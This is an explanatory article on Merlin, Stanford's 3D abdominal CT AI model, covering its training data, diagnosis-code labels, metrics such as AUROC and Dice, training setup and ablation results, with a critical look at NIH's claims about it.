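# Merlin, Stanford's general-purpose AI model for 3D abdominal CT scans

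## What Merlin is and how to read its results

Merlin is an artificial intelligence model for computed tomography (CT) scans of the abdomen. It takes in a whole scan as a single three-dimensional image. Researchers can use the same model to check for an enlarged spleen or fluid around the lungs, predict which diagnosis codes a hospital gave the patient, estimate the risk of a later disease, outline organs, and draft a radiology report. A team led from Stanford University, with funding from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), published Merlin in *Nature* on 4 March 2026. The team also released the code, the trained model and 25,494 scans with their reports. At the time of publication, regulators had not approved Merlin for use on patients, though the researchers hoped to get approval for the simpler tasks.

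### Publication and funding

The two first authors, Louis Blankemeier and Ashwin Kumar, did the work as graduate students at Stanford. Akshay Chaudhari, a Stanford professor of radiology and biomedical data science, guided the project. Other authors work at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, at the University of California, Berkeley, and at hospitals in Brazil, Switzerland and Taiwan.

The preprint *Merlin* (Blankemeier, Cohen and colleagues, 2024), posted on 28 June 2024, described a model with the same 15,331 training scans, 752 test tasks and main scores, to three decimal places, as the version later published in *Nature*. Most of the later changes were to testing and release. In 2024 the team tested the model on 7,000 clinical scans from one other institution. The final version, *Merlin* (Blankemeier, Kumar and colleagues, 2024), is cited by the year of its first posting but dates from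 March 2026. It expanded the outside test to 44,098 scans from three sites, including 6,243 chest scans, and added comparisons with a wider range of rival designs. The team also released the dataset, which the preprint had only promised, after manually checking it for personal health information. The main scores published in 2026 therefore date from mid-2024, which matters when comparing them with those of newer systems.

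NIH's press announcement of 4 March, *Automated CT scan analysis could fast-track clinical assessments* (2026), lists six grants, two each from the institutes for biomedical imaging and bioengineering; heart, lung and blood; and arthritis, musculoskeletal and skin diseases. It also lists a contract with the Medical Imaging and Data Resource Center, which the imaging institute funds. Blankemeier and colleagues also acknowledge a seventh NIH grant, two contracts from the federal health research agency ARPA-H, and support for one author from the Promedica Foundation. They state that no funder took part in the study's design, analysis or writing.

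### What a hospital records about an abdominal CT

A CT scanner takes X-rays from many angles, and a computer turns them into cross-sectional pictures, or slices. The slices of one scan, stacked in order, make up a CT volume. An abdominal scan can have 300 or more slices. It shows the liver, kidneys, bowel, blood vessels, part of the spine and the base of the lungs, and a radiologist has to look at all of it.

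Blankemeier and colleagues say reading an abdominal CT scan often takes 20 minutes. *Time Is Money*, a study of radiologists' reading times, gives a mean of 15.84 minutes over 57 abdominal scans, though one of its two readers averaged nearly 20 minutes across all body parts. Americans have more than 85 million CT scans a year, and about a quarter are abdominal, so at 20 minutes each, reading the abdominal scans takes about seven million hours a year. The number of US training posts for radiologists has hardly kept pace, rising from 1,011 in 2006 to 1,113 in 2020.

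Each scan comes with a radiologist's report and a set of ICD codes. The report's findings section describes the organs one by one, with entries as short as "gallbladder: surgically absent", and its impressions section briefly summarizes what matters most clinically. ICD codes are the standard codes that hospitals use to record diagnoses and bill for them. Since many ICD codes mean nearly the same thing, researchers group them into phenotypes, or phecodes.

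A diagnosis code describes the patient's visit, so the scan may not show the condition it names. A patient with a code for high blood pressure can have an abdomen that looks normal. Blankemeier and colleagues therefore treat the codes as "weak supervision", a rough guide to what is in the image.

### Why earlier tools did one job or used flat images

By May 2024, the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared 882 devices that use machine learning, 671 of them for radiology. Developers usually build such a tool by collecting scans, paying experts to label them for one condition, and training a model on the labels. The finished model is of no use for other diseases, so they start from scratch for the next one, even if the scans show the same organs. Alibaba's DAMO Academy, which published a rival abdominal CT model in September 2026, says a single-disease model typically takes two years of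 work (季, 2026, *首个专家级通用医疗影像AI登上《科学》，可通过腹部CT识别146种病症*).

Vision-language models avoid much of that labelling because they train on images together with text, and hospitals already have a report for every scan. But most of those built for radiology work on flat images such as chest X-rays. An abdominal CT has hundreds of slices and a report that can exceed 300 words, and training on pairs that large takes computing power that hospitals and universities often lack.

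Some groups have run a 2D model over the slices, one at a time or in chunks, and pooled the results. Blankemeier and colleagues consider this inefficient. They argue that a model should combine features across all three dimensions because anatomy, unlike consecutive video frames, changes quickly in every direction. The review *Foundation Models in Medical Imaging* (2025) still described fully 3D models as "not yet widespread" and attributed this to the shortage of large 3D datasets and the cost of training.

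### Encoders, embeddings and contrastive training

An encoder is the part of a model that turns an image or text into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Merlin has one encoder for scans and another for text, and for comparing the two, each produces an embedding of 512 numbers. The numbers work like coordinates, so inputs with similar embeddings lie close together.

Before contrastive training, the position of a scan's embedding is unrelated to that of its report's embedding. During training on three scans and their reports, for example, the computer calculates the similarity between each scan's embedding and each report's, which gives nine values. It then adjusts both encoders to make the three true pairs more similar and the six false pairs less similar. After many rounds over thousands of scans, a scan that shows free fluid in the abdomen (ascites) tends to lie near text that mentions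 such fluid.

A user can then check a scan for a finding by describing the finding in words. For ascites, the user embeds the scan, several phrases like "large volume ascites present" and several like "no ascites", then checks which set of phrases is closer to the scan on average. Researchers call this zero-shot classification because the model was not trained on labels for that finding.

*Foundation Models in Radiology* (Paschali, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a review by several of the same Stanford researchers, describes foundation models as models that train on very large collections of unlabeled data and then perform well on a variety of tasks. Merlin fits that description, except that its training data was not entirely unlabeled. Nobody labeled scans by hand, but the team trained the scan encoder to predict diagnosis codes as well as to match reports, and the codes served as labels.

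### Four scores

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well the model ranks scans. It is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen scan from a patient with a condition than to one from a patient without it. Suppose two patients have the condition and score 0.9 and 0.4, while three do not and score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The model orders five of the six possible pairs correctly, missing only 0.4 against 0.6, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Random guessing would give an AUROC of about 0.5.

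AUROC is different from accuracy, although NIH's summary *Machine learning analysis of CT scans* (17 March 2026) uses the word "accuracy" for Merlin's AUROC figures. If 3 patients in 100 have a disease, a program that always answers "no" is 97% accurate but has an AUROC of 0.5.

For rare conditions, AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, is often more informative than AUROC. Suppose a model ranks 100 scans from most to least suspicious, and the only two from patients with the disease come 5th and 10th. True cases make up one of the first 5 scans and two of the first 10. Both shares are 0.20, so their average, the AUPRC, is 0.20. The AUROC is 0.94 because the model ranks both patients above nearly everyone else, but anyone acting on the top 10 scans would meet four false alarms for every real case. Guessing would give an AUPRC of about 0.02, the share of patients who have the disease.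 Merlin's predictions of diagnosis codes show a similar pattern, with an average AUROC of 0.812 and an average AUPRC of 0.142 for phenotypes present in an average of 3.1% of the test scans.

The F1 score measures how well the model gives yes-or-no answers. Suppose ten scans contain a finding, and the model flags twelve scans, eight of them correctly. Its precision is 8/12 (0.67) and its recall is 8/10 (0.80). F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, twice their product divided by their sum, which is 0.73 here. The score depends heavily on how common the finding is in the test set. A program that flags every scan gets an F1 of 0.67 if half the scans have the finding, but under 0.10 if one in twenty does. Blankemeier and colleagues used equal numbers of positive and negative scans in their main test of findings, so flagging every scan would score 0.67 on that test, compared with the 0.741 they report.

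The Dice score does the same for outlines. It is twice the overlap between two outlines, divided by the sum of their sizes. If a reference outline of the spleen covers 100 voxels (3D pixels), the model's outline covers 80, and 72 voxels lie in both, the Dice score is (2 × 72)/(100 + 80), or 0.80. A perfect match scores 1.

Most of the scores come with a 95% confidence interval. The team calculated these intervals by redrawing the test set at random 1,000 times, with repeats allowed, and measuring how much the score varied. For five-year disease prediction, the average AUROC is 0.757, with an interval from 0.743 to 0.772. The interval accounts for chance in which patients ended up in the test set, but not for how the score might change at a different hospital with different scanners.

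When the Merlin paper compares two models, the percentage improvements it reports are often relative. For example, it describes an F1 score of 0.741 as a 16% increase over another model's 0.641, although the scores differ by ten points.

### What the 752 tasks are

The figure of 752 comes from adding up everything the team tested, and the parts are of very unequal size.

| Type of task | Number | Share | Further training needed | Main score |
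|---|---|---|---|---|
| Findings from text prompts | 31 | 4.1% | No | F1 |
| Phenotypes (grouped diagnosis codes) | 692 | 92.0% | No | AUROC, AUPRC |
| Matching a scan to its report | 2 | 0.3% | No | How often the right match ranks first |
| Disease within five years | 6 | 0.8% | Yes | AUROC |
| Writing a report | 1 | 0.1% | Yes | Similarity to the radiologist's text |
| Outlining organs | 20 | 2.7% | Yes | Dice |

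Diagnosis codes make up 92% of the tasks, leaving 60 others. The 692 phenotypes overlap because they form a hierarchy. A patient who is positive for a specific phenotype also counts as positive for the broader ones above it, so a good score on one tends to go with good scores on related ones. Some phenotypes represent symptoms, including the most common group, abdominal pain. The paper's main text averages over 692 phenotypes, but its supplementary tables average over 691. Of the 1,692 phenotypes in the full data, the team tested only those with more than 20 positive scans in the test set.

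The 31 findings include 30 abdominal findings, which the team drew up with three radiologists, and spine fractures in a public dataset. The two matching tasks start with a scan and look for the findings section or the impressions section that belongs to it. The team also ran both tasks in reverse, from text to scan, but didn't count these as separate tasks. Eight of the 20 "organs" are bones (seven vertebrae and the sacrum).

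The Merlin paper lists 725 tasks as working without adapting the model and 27 as needing more training. "Without adapting" has its usual meaning for the findings and matching tasks, because the model had no labels for them. But Merlin can predict phenotypes without adaptation because half of its original training was predicting phenotypes, on other patients from the same hospital. The phenotype tasks are a fair test of how well that training worked, but they are ordinary supervised prediction, and calling this "off-the-shelf" can make it sound like more.

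The remaining 27 tasks each need further training or an added component. The team trained Merlin further on patients with known later diagnoses to predict chronic kidney disease, osteoporosis, cardiovascular disease, ischemic heart disease, hypertension or diabetes. The team also added a separate language model to write reports and a decoder to produce outlines by turning the encoder's output back into a 3D map.

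### What NIH claimed for Merlin

NIH's announcement of 4 March makes three claims that most later coverage repeats, but some of its numbers are a little imprecise. It mentions nearly one million diagnosis codes in training, while the paper reports 1.84 million. It also mentions more than 50,000 unseen abdominal scans in testing, while the paper's hospital test sets total 42,992 abdominal scans and 6,243 chest scans. NIH describes AUROC more carefully than the summary that followed two weeks later, correctly explaining that Merlin picked the right one of two scans over 81% of the time.

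The first claim about Merlin is that one general-purpose model handles more than 750 tasks in six categories. That is true as a count, and the table above shows the proportion of tasks in each category.

The second is that Merlin can predict disease years before it begins. NIH says the model could tell which patients were at higher risk over the next five years 75% of the time, against 68% for "the other model". That model was a version of the same network, trained only on everyday photographs before the team fine-tuned it for the task. In the paper's supplement, its average AUROC is 0.68 with a tenth of the labelled examples and 0.71 with all of them. Merlin's 75% also used all of them, so 0.71 is the matching figure. No radiologists attempted the task, so the suggestion in both NIH texts that Merlin may pick up signs invisible to the human eye is a hypothesis.

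The third and boldest claim is that Merlin, in NIH's words, "exceeded or matched the specialist models across all tasks". Whether this holds depends on which specialist models it is compared with and how much data they get. The paper itself reports at least one narrow exception. With the full set of training scans, nnU-Net, a standard tool for outlining organs, had an average Dice score about 0.006 higher than Merlin's.

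## Assembling the training data from hospital records

Merlin's training data came from ordinary patient care. The Stanford researchers searched the hospital's records for abdominal CT scans and paired each one with the radiologist's report and the diagnosis codes from the same visit.

### Finding the scans

The team searched STARR, Stanford's repository of patient records for research, for nine of the procedure codes that US hospitals use to bill imaging exams. The codes cover CT of the abdomen, the pelvis or both, with and without contrast dye. *Merlin Plus* (Bassi, Li and colleagues, 2026), which expands the dataset with outlines of tumors, lists all nine.

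Blankemeier and colleagues collected 25,528 scans from 18,321 patients, using consecutive exams from December 2012 to October 2018. Because they took every exam in turn rather than choosing clear or interesting cases, diseases appear about as often as they did among the people Stanford was scanning. Most patients had a single scan, but in the version later released, 3,830 had at least two and 1,524 had at least three.

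One exam usually produces several series, or stacks of slices. The scanner may pass over the patient at different times after the dye goes in, and the hospital may save the same pass at more than one slice thickness. From each exam, the team kept only the series with the most axial slices (cross-sections at right angles to the spine), to get as much information as possible. The chosen series average 416 slices.

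Choosing the series with the most slices risked selecting one taken without contrast dye. Radiologists often describe how a lesion takes up the dye, so the report could then describe things that were not visible in the images given to the model. Scanner records of the contrast phase are often missing or wrong, so the team used an open-source program, which some of them had helped to develop, to work out the phase from the images. It classified 97% of the series as portal venous phase, about a minute after the injection, when the dye has reached the liver through the portal vein. It classified 2.4% as the later, delayed phase, 0.45% as the earlier, arterial phase, and 0.26% as having no contrast.

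So the mismatch was rare, but the collection has only about 115 arterial scans and 66 without contrast dye. It is surprising that so few lack contrast, given that three of the nine procedure codes are for exams without it. Doctors often order such exams for suspected kidney stones, or for patients whose kidneys may not tolerate the dye. A hospital would need to test Merlin before using it on scans without contrast, because the published Stanford scores come almost entirely from scans with contrast.

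### Cutting up the reports

The team used only the findings section of each report for training, because it is more detailed than the impressions. A script extracted this section using regular expressions (search patterns for text). The findings come to about 10 million tokens (words or pieces of words), or 394 per scan.

Blankemeier and colleagues suspected that training on whole findings sections would cause two problems. The model might learn to match a scan to its report from one short, striking phrase and ignore the rest. Users would also query the model with phrases of a few words, which look very different from a full report. The script therefore also split each findings section into twelve parts: base of the chest; liver and bile ducts; gallbladder; spleen; pancreas; adrenal glands; kidneys and ureters; stomach and bowel; abdominal cavity; pelvic organs; blood vessels and lymph nodes;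 and bones and muscles.

If a report contains "gallbladder: surgically absent. spleen: normal," the script puts "surgically absent" in the gallbladder part and "normal" in a separate spleen part. Training alternates between full findings sections at one step and single parts at the next. All the parts in a batch describe the same region, so the model has to tell one gallbladder description from another, for example, which is harder than telling a gallbladder from a spleen. This method greatly improved how well Merlin later recognized findings from text prompts.

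If the search pattern fails for an organ in a report, the script uses the full report instead. This keeps all the text, but the model then has to compare a long report with other patients' one-line descriptions of a single organ. Blankemeier and colleagues don't report how often this happened. Headings vary even at Stanford, where one radiologist's report reprinted in the paper uses "bowel" and another's uses "gastrointestinal tract" instead.

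Stanford's radiologists record normal organs with a standard template, which makes the reports easier to split into sections but can also introduce errors. In one of the reprinted reports, the pancreas entry is "normal", although the patient had recently had a Whipple procedure, an operation that removes the head of the pancreas. The radiologist described the surgery under "bowel" and, Blankemeier and colleagues conclude, overlooked a default entry in the template. Someone reading the whole report would notice the contradiction, but if the script splits such a report for training, the model gets the false pancreas entry by itself.

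### From 16,553 codes to 1,692 phenotypes

The team also attached every ICD code the hospital recorded for the visit that included the scan. US hospitals switched from ICD-9 to ICD-10 in October 2015, midway through the collection period, so the data contain both. There are 954,013 ICD-9 entries, with 5,686 distinct codes, and 2,041,280 ICD-10 entries, with 10,867 distinct codes. The total is 2,995,293 entries, or about 117 per scan. This presumably includes repeats, since few patients have 117 separate diagnoses.

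NIH's announcement and later summary both put the number of training codes at nearly one million instead of 1.84 million, probably because NIH used the total of 954,013 ICD-9 entries for all 25,528 scans. If so, its figure leaves out the ICD-10 codes and wrongly includes scans that the team held back for validation and testing.

Many of the 16,553 distinct codes describe conditions that may look alike on a scan. Blankemeier and colleagues give the example of ICD-9 codes V12.55, a personal history of pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lungs), and 415, acute pulmonary heart disease. They grouped the codes into 1,692 phenotypes using the phecode map, a table first made for genetic studies of medical records.

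For example, the ICD-10 code E11.21, for type 2 diabetes with kidney disease, maps to phenotype 250.22, type 2 diabetes with renal manifestations. The ICD-9 code 250.40, used before the switch, maps to the same phenotype. Phenotype 250.22 belongs to 250.2 (type 2 diabetes), which belongs to 250 (diabetes mellitus), and the team marks a patient with either code as positive for all three. Otherwise the patient would be wrongly labeled as negative for diabetes, and the model would learn from that error. A positive label only carries upwards, so a patient whose record mentions type 2 diabetes but no complication is positive for 250.2 and 250, and negative for 250.22.

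The label for each scan is then a row of 1,692 ones and zeros. In the example, the positions for 250.22, 250.2 and 250 are ones, as are those for any other conditions the hospital recorded during the visit. Repeated codes don't change the label.

### Why the codes are weak labels

A one in that row doesn't guarantee that the condition is visible in the scan. Diabetes is a disorder of blood sugar, and the kidneys of a patient with early diabetic kidney disease can look normal on CT. A model can learn at most the signs that tend to accompany diabetes, such as fat around the organs or calcium in the arteries. V12.55 records a past clot in the lungs, which may have dissolved years ago, and most of the lungs lie above the area that an abdominal scan covers.

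Timing is another problem, because the codes cover the whole visit. If a patient has a scan on the first day of a two-week stay and catches pneumonia on the tenth, the scan still gets a positive label for pneumonia. Two scans from the same stay get identical labels even if the patient's condition changed in between.

The zeros are no more reliable, because a zero means that nobody recorded the condition during that visit. A long-standing illness may go unrecorded if it had nothing to do with the reason for the visit. A radiologist may mention small gallstones in the report without anyone entering a code for them.

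The reports partly make up for this, since they describe the image itself. But the codes for the test scans come from the same process, so Merlin's phenotype scores measure how well it predicts what the hospital recorded, which can differ from what the patient had.

### Training, validation and test splits

The team used about 60% of the scans to train Merlin, 20% to check it during development (validation), and the remaining 20% for the final tests.

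| Split | Scans | Patients | Slices | Tokens in findings | ICD codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 15,331 | 11,010 | 6,387,231 | 6,036,645 | 1,839,559 |
| Validation | 5,060 | 3,644 | 2,099,217 | 1,985,925 | 557,927 |
| Test | 5,137 | 3,667 | 2,142,061 | 2,029,001 | 597,807 |
| Total | 25,528 | 18,321 | 10,628,509 | 10,051,571 | 2,995,293 |

Keeping all of a patient's scans in the same split matters because a person's bones, organs and surgical scars change little from one scan to the next. A model trained on one scan might do well on another partly by recognizing the patient.

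The patient counts indicate that no patient appears in more than one split. The three splits have 11,010, 3,644 and 3,667 patients, which add up to 18,321, the number of patients in the whole dataset. If any patient were in two splits, the sum would be larger than that total. The team must have meant this when they wrote in the Merlin paper that multiple scans from one patient do not exist "in a single split". Read literally, that can't be right, because 11,010 patients supplied 15,331 training scans.

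Bassi and colleagues, who had de-identified patient IDs, report 18,317 patients in the released dataset, which is slightly smaller than the full one. The full dataset therefore has at least 18,317 different patients, so the Merlin paper's total could include at most four duplicates, even if it was calculated by adding the patient counts of the three splits.

### Who the patients were

The patients' average age was 53.8, with a standard deviation of 19.5 years. The paper gives these figures for sex, self-reported race or ethnicity, and care setting:

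| Group | Patients | Share of all patients |
|---|---|---|
| Female | 10,254 | 56.0% |
| Male | 8,065 | 44.0% |
| Non-Hispanic White | 8,660 | 47.3% |
| Asian | 2,673 | 14.6% |
| Black | 952 | 5.2% |
| Hispanic White | 515 | 2.8% |
| Pacific Islander | 294 | 1.6% |
| Native American | 65 | 0.4% |
| Race or ethnicity unknown | 5,127 | 28.0% |
| Inpatient | 6,834 | 37.3% |
| Emergency | 6,388 | 34.9% |
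| Outpatient | 2,959 | 16.2% |
| Observation (in hospital, not formally admitted) | 1,452 | 7.9% |

Race or ethnicity is unknown for more than a quarter of the patients, which makes the other shares hard to interpret. Even among patients whose group is known, about 7% are Black and 4% Hispanic White, well below the Black and Hispanic shares of the US population. Some groups are too small to test separately. For example, if the 65 Native American patients were divided in the same proportions as the full dataset, about 13 would be in the test set.

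The dataset originally released left out demographic details, so outside researchers could not use it to check whether Merlin works equally well for different groups of patients. Bassi and colleagues have since added age, sex, race and scanner details so that others can look for such bias.

The dataset also leans towards people who were acutely ill. Inpatients and emergency patients make up 72% of the total, while outpatients, who come in for scheduled scans such as cancer follow-ups, make up only 16%. (Johns Hopkins University's *Merlin Plus* page, which offers organ outlines for the same scans, describes them all as coming from the emergency department, but the paper's figure is 35%.) The skew towards sicker patients matters to anyone hoping to use Merlin to screen fairly healthy adults.

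The scans also come from a narrow range of equipment. GE scanners produced 61% of the training and validation scans, and Siemens scanners produced 39%. Two scans came from Philips scanners and none from Canon. Nearly all have slices 1 to 3 mm thick. Hospitals with other scanners or thicker slices have to rely on the tests at outside hospitals to judge how well Merlin might work for them.

### Consent, de-identification and release

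An institutional review board, which reviews research on people, approved the use of the data and waived informed consent because the study used existing records. To support this use, Blankemeier and colleagues cite a 2020 ethical framework by David Larson and colleagues for responsibly reusing clinical images to benefit future patients and society. Two of the framework's five authors, Nigam Shah and Curtis Langlotz, also co-wrote the Merlin paper, so the framework is better read as the team's own position than as an outside endorsement.

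Without individual consent, patients' privacy depends heavily on de-identification. Hospitals store CT scans in a format called DICOM, which can hold the patient's name and date of birth alongside the image. According to Johns Hopkins University, converting each chosen series to a simpler format, NIfTI, removed the identifying details. Reports are harder to clean because a name can appear anywhere in the text. The team manually checked both scans and reports before release. Stanford AIMI, the center that shares them, provides its data free of charge for non-commercial research, according to its *AIMI Shared Datasets* page.

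The expanded version also has scan dates and de-identified patient IDs, which researchers need to follow a tumor over time. But each added detail makes a record a little easier to trace to a person.

NIH's announcement, citing the researchers, calls the data the largest collection of abdominal CT scans to date. This can only be true among collections available to other groups, since one of the outside hospitals in Merlin's own tests supplied almost 26,000 abdominal scans.

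The public dataset has 25,494 scans, 34 fewer than the team collected. *NV-Reason-CT* (2026), which introduces a newer CT model and tests it on the Merlin data, lists the released splits as 15,314 scans for training, 5,055 for validation and 5,125 for testing. The training set is therefore missing 17 scans, the validation set 5 and the test set 12. Blankemeier and colleagues don't explain the gap, but the privacy review is the likely reason. The missing scans are only about 0.1% of the data, but anyone who repeats the tests on the public scans will probably get slightly different scores from the published ones.

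## Training the model on a single GPU

The Stanford team trained Merlin on one NVIDIA A6000, a workstation graphics card (GPU) with 48 GB of memory. Training took about 160 hours, just under a week. Whole CT volumes quickly fill that memory, which explains several of the design choices below.

### Preparing a scan

Scanners save images with different orientations and voxel sizes, so the software first makes them uniform. It reorients every scan so that the axes run from left to right, back to front and feet to head. It then resamples the scan to voxels that measure 1.5 by 1.5 mm within a slice and 3 mm from one slice to the next.

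CT measures how strongly tissue absorbs X-rays in Hounsfield units, with air at about −1000 and water at 0. The software then clips values to between −1000 and 1000 and rescales them to between 0 and 1, so water becomes 0.5. This range covers everything from air in the bowel to most bone, but differences between soft tissues become small after rescaling. A liver lesion 40 units darker than the tissue around it differs by only 0.02. Radiologists looking for such lesions usually narrow the display to a few hundred units.

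Finally, the software pads or crops the scan around its center to 224 × 224 × 160 voxels, a block 33.6 cm wide, 33.6 cm deep and 48 cm tall. In scans of broad patients, cropping removes some skin and fat at the sides. A scan with 416 slices, the average in the collection, covers 52 cm of the body if the slices are 1.25 mm apart. Resampling reduces it to 173 slices, and cropping removes about 2 cm at each end.

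If each original slice has the usual 512 × 512 pixels, this scan shrinks from 109 million voxels to 8 million. A 2 mm kidney stone then takes up less than one voxel. Blankemeier and colleagues expect higher input resolution to improve the model, at least up to the resolution of the original scan.

### The image encoder

Merlin's image encoder is a ResNet152, a convolutional network with 152 layers. A convolution slides a small grid of weights, called a filter or kernel, across the image and calculates a weighted sum of the values under the grid at each position. Early layers detect simple features such as edges, and later layers combine these into larger patterns.

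ResNets were originally 2D networks for photographs. To get a 3D version, the team "inflated" a 2D ResNet already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled everyday photographs. Inflating a 3 × 3 filter means copying its weights along the third axis to make a 3 × 3 × 3 filter. A filter that responds to an edge in a photograph then responds to an edge that continues through neighboring slices, such as the surface of the liver.

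The network gradually reduces the scan's resolution until its last layer is a grid of 7 × 7 × 10 positions, with 2,048 numbers at each. Each position corresponds to a cube of the body about 4.8 cm on a side, although its numbers also depend on the surrounding tissue. The encoder condenses the grid into 2,048 numbers for the whole scan. One output layer uses these numbers to calculate a probability for each of the 1,692 phenotypes, and another uses them to produce the 512-number embedding for comparison with text.

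Most 3D vision-language models use vision transformers rather than a convolutional encoder like Merlin's, according to *Efficient Self-Supervised Adaptation of 3D Abdominal Vision-Language Model for Institution-Specific HCC Classification* (2026), which adapts Merlin to classify liver cancer. Transformers divide an image into patches and compare the patches with one another, so they typically need a lot of memory and several GPUs. The paper credits Merlin's encoder with making it possible to train on full volumes with a single A6000 GPU.

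### The text encoder

The team encoded the reports with Clinical Longformer, a language model that other researchers had trained on clinical text. It accepts up to 4,096 tokens. Many older language models stop at 512, and 21% of the findings sections are longer than that. OpenCLIP and BioMedCLIP, which the team used for comparison, accept only 77 and 256 tokens. A 77-token limit would cover only about the first fifth of an average findings section.

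### The loss for diagnosis codes

A loss is a number that measures how wrong the model's outputs are, and training adjusts the weights to lower it. Merlin has one loss for codes and one for reports.

For codes, the team used binary cross-entropy. Let yₖ be 1 if the patient's record includes phenotype k and 0 if it doesn't, and let pₖ be the probability that the model gives it. Averaged over the phenotypes, the loss for one scan is:

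Code loss = −(1/1692) Σₖ ( yₖ ln pₖ + (1 − yₖ) ln(1 − pₖ) )

If the model gives a patient an 80% chance of having a code for diabetes, diabetes adds −ln 0.8, or 0.22, to the sum when the code is in the record and −ln 0.2, or 1.61, when it isn't. A confident mistake adds much more to the sum than a cautious one.

### The loss for matching reports

For reports, the team used InfoNCE, a contrastive loss. The GPU processes a batch of N scans and their N reports together. Let sᵢⱼ be the cosine similarity between the embeddings of scan i and report j, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. The loss for finding the right report for each scan is:

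Matching loss = −(1/N) Σᵢ ln( exp(sᵢᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ/τ) )

The fraction is the share of the total that goes to the scan's own report. The temperature τ controls how much small differences in similarity count. In the usual form of this loss, the computer also calculates the same quantity from each report to the scans and averages the two.

In a batch of three scans and their reports, with a temperature of 0.1, scan A might have a similarity of 0.6 with its own report, 0.4 with report B and 0.1 with report C. Dividing by the temperature gives 6, 4 and 1, and the exponentials are 403.4, 54.6 and 2.7. The right report's share of the total is 403.4/460.7, or 0.876, so scan A's loss is −ln 0.876, or 0.13. If report B also had a similarity of 0.6, the right report's share would fall to about 0.50 and the loss would rise to 0.70. If all three reports had the same similarity, the loss would be ln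 3, or 1.10.

### What a batch of 18 means for matching

Merlin trained on batches of 18 scans paired with their reports, the most that fit on the GPU. For each scan, the model had to distinguish the correct report from 17 others, so random guessing would succeed one time in 18.

Matching a scan to its report within a batch is fairly easy. A report that mentions a uterus can't belong to a man, so the model can rule out many wrong answers without any knowledge of disease. A finding present in 3% of scans appears in only about 42% of batches, and two or more patients have it in only one batch in ten, so the model rarely needs to learn what distinguishes one case of it from another.

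Larger batches would make matching harder, and Blankemeier and colleagues list them as a likely improvement, but they require a lot of computing resources with 3D scans. *Jolia* (2026), which introduces a newer model for chest and abdominal CT, describes training on eight NVIDIA H100 GPUs to reach a batch size of 48.

But larger batches may also worsen another problem, which is that the loss treats every other patient's report as wrong, even if it describes the scan well. Suppose 12 of the 18 gallbladder descriptions in a batch are "normal". The text encoder gives all 12 the same embedding, so the right one can't get more than a twelfth of the probability, and the loss for those patients can't fall below ln 12, or about 2.48.

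If the 12 descriptions mean the same thing but differ in wording, the model can lower the loss further only by learning to tell patients apart by phrasing or by incidental marks on the image. Gao, Kumar and colleagues (2026) showed how this affects training in *Rethinking Contrastive Targets in Radiology Language-Image Pretraining*. On chest X-rays with batches of 128, their model's ability to recognize findings from text prompts rose and then declined while the loss kept falling. With batches of 1,024, the model learned almost nothing. The same failures appeared with artificial images of colored shapes and matching captions, so they don't depend on medical images or language.

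Gao and colleagues split each training update into two parts. The useful part moves a scan towards every text that is true of it. The other part moves it towards its own report and away from the other true texts. At the start of training, if m of the B texts in a batch are true of a scan, the squared size of the second part is B(m − 1)/(B − m) times that of the first. This ratio is 16 with 9 true texts out of 18 and 178 with 90 out of 180, so the useful part makes up a much smaller share of the update in the larger batch.

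Their remedy is to count a text as a match for any image it describes correctly, according to facts that a program extracts from the reports beforehand. They tested this on Merlin's design with its default training settings. When they trained on whole reports, the average AUROC over 30 findings peaked at 0.679 and later fell by about five points. Training on single sentences raised the peak to 0.758, and correcting the matches raised it to 0.793. They didn't vary the batch size on CT, but on chest X-rays with corrected matches, larger batches helped, up to 512. A hospital with more GPUs should therefore probably fix the matches before it enlarges the batch.

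### Settings and cost

Two techniques saved enough memory to fit 18 scans on the GPU. Mixed precision stores many of the numbers in 16 bits instead of 32, which halves the space they take. Gradient checkpointing discards most intermediate results and recalculates them when updating the weights, which makes training slower. The team applied gradient checkpointing to both encoders.

The team used AdamW, a standard method for updating weights, with β values of 0.9 and 0.999. The learning rate, which controls the size of each update, started at 0.00001 and followed a cosine curve that would reach zero after 300 epochs (passes through the training data). But the run lasted only 100 epochs, so the learning rate fell by only a quarter. Blankemeier and colleagues released a weights file whose name ends in "epoch_99", which fits a 100-epoch run if the count started at zero.

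Training on 15,331 scans for 100 epochs took about 85,000 batches, at just under 7 seconds each. Only every other batch used whole findings sections, so the model trained on each scan with its full section about 50 times and with each of the section's twelve parts about four times.

The 160 hours cover one training run. A hospital would need many more to repeat the team's experiments on different designs, but not to adopt the final recipe.

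### Which choices made a difference

To find out what each choice contributed, the team ran ablation experiments, retraining the model with changes to the starting weights, the way of combining codes with reports, and the splitting of reports into parts. The table shows the results on Stanford's test set. Its last two columns give the share of scans for which the model ranked the right text first out of 64.

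| Starting weights | Training | Reports | F1 for findings | AUROC for phenotypes | Right findings section first | Right impressions section first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | Codes and reports jointly | Split | 0.741 | 0.812 | 0.696 | 0.253 |
| Photographs | Codes and reports jointly | Whole | 0.656 | 0.814 | 0.726 | 0.275 |
| Photographs | Codes first, then reports | Split | 0.735 | 0.807 | 0.561 | 0.228 |
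| Photographs | Codes first, then reports | Whole | 0.669 | 0.804 | 0.547 | 0.220 |
| Photographs | Reports only | Split | 0.730 | – | 0.692 | 0.265 |
| Random | Codes and reports jointly | Split | 0.698 | 0.786 | 0.583 | 0.202 |

The first row is the released model.

Starting Merlin from weights trained on photographs instead of random weights improved every score. F1 rose by 0.043, and the share of findings sections ranked first rose by 11 percentage points. Edges and textures matter in both photographs and CT scans, even though the images look very different, and 15,331 scans are few for training a network this deep from scratch.

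The team compared joint training with staged training. In the staged version, it first trained the image encoder on codes alone, with batches of 22 and a learning rate ten times higher. It then added the reports but kept the code loss at a low weight so that the model would not forget what it had learned. Joint training scored only 0.006 higher on F1, but it scored 0.696 against 0.561 at matching findings sections.

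Small differences in F1 may be due to chance, because randomness in training makes two runs of the same recipe produce slightly different models. The published confidence intervals don't account for this. Working with Merlin's design, Patsatzi, Kumar and colleagues repeated training four times and found a standard deviation of 0.006 in F1 (*Reference-Guided Data Curation for 3D Medical Vision-Language Pretraining*, 2026). The advantage of joint over staged training in F1 is no bigger than this standard deviation.

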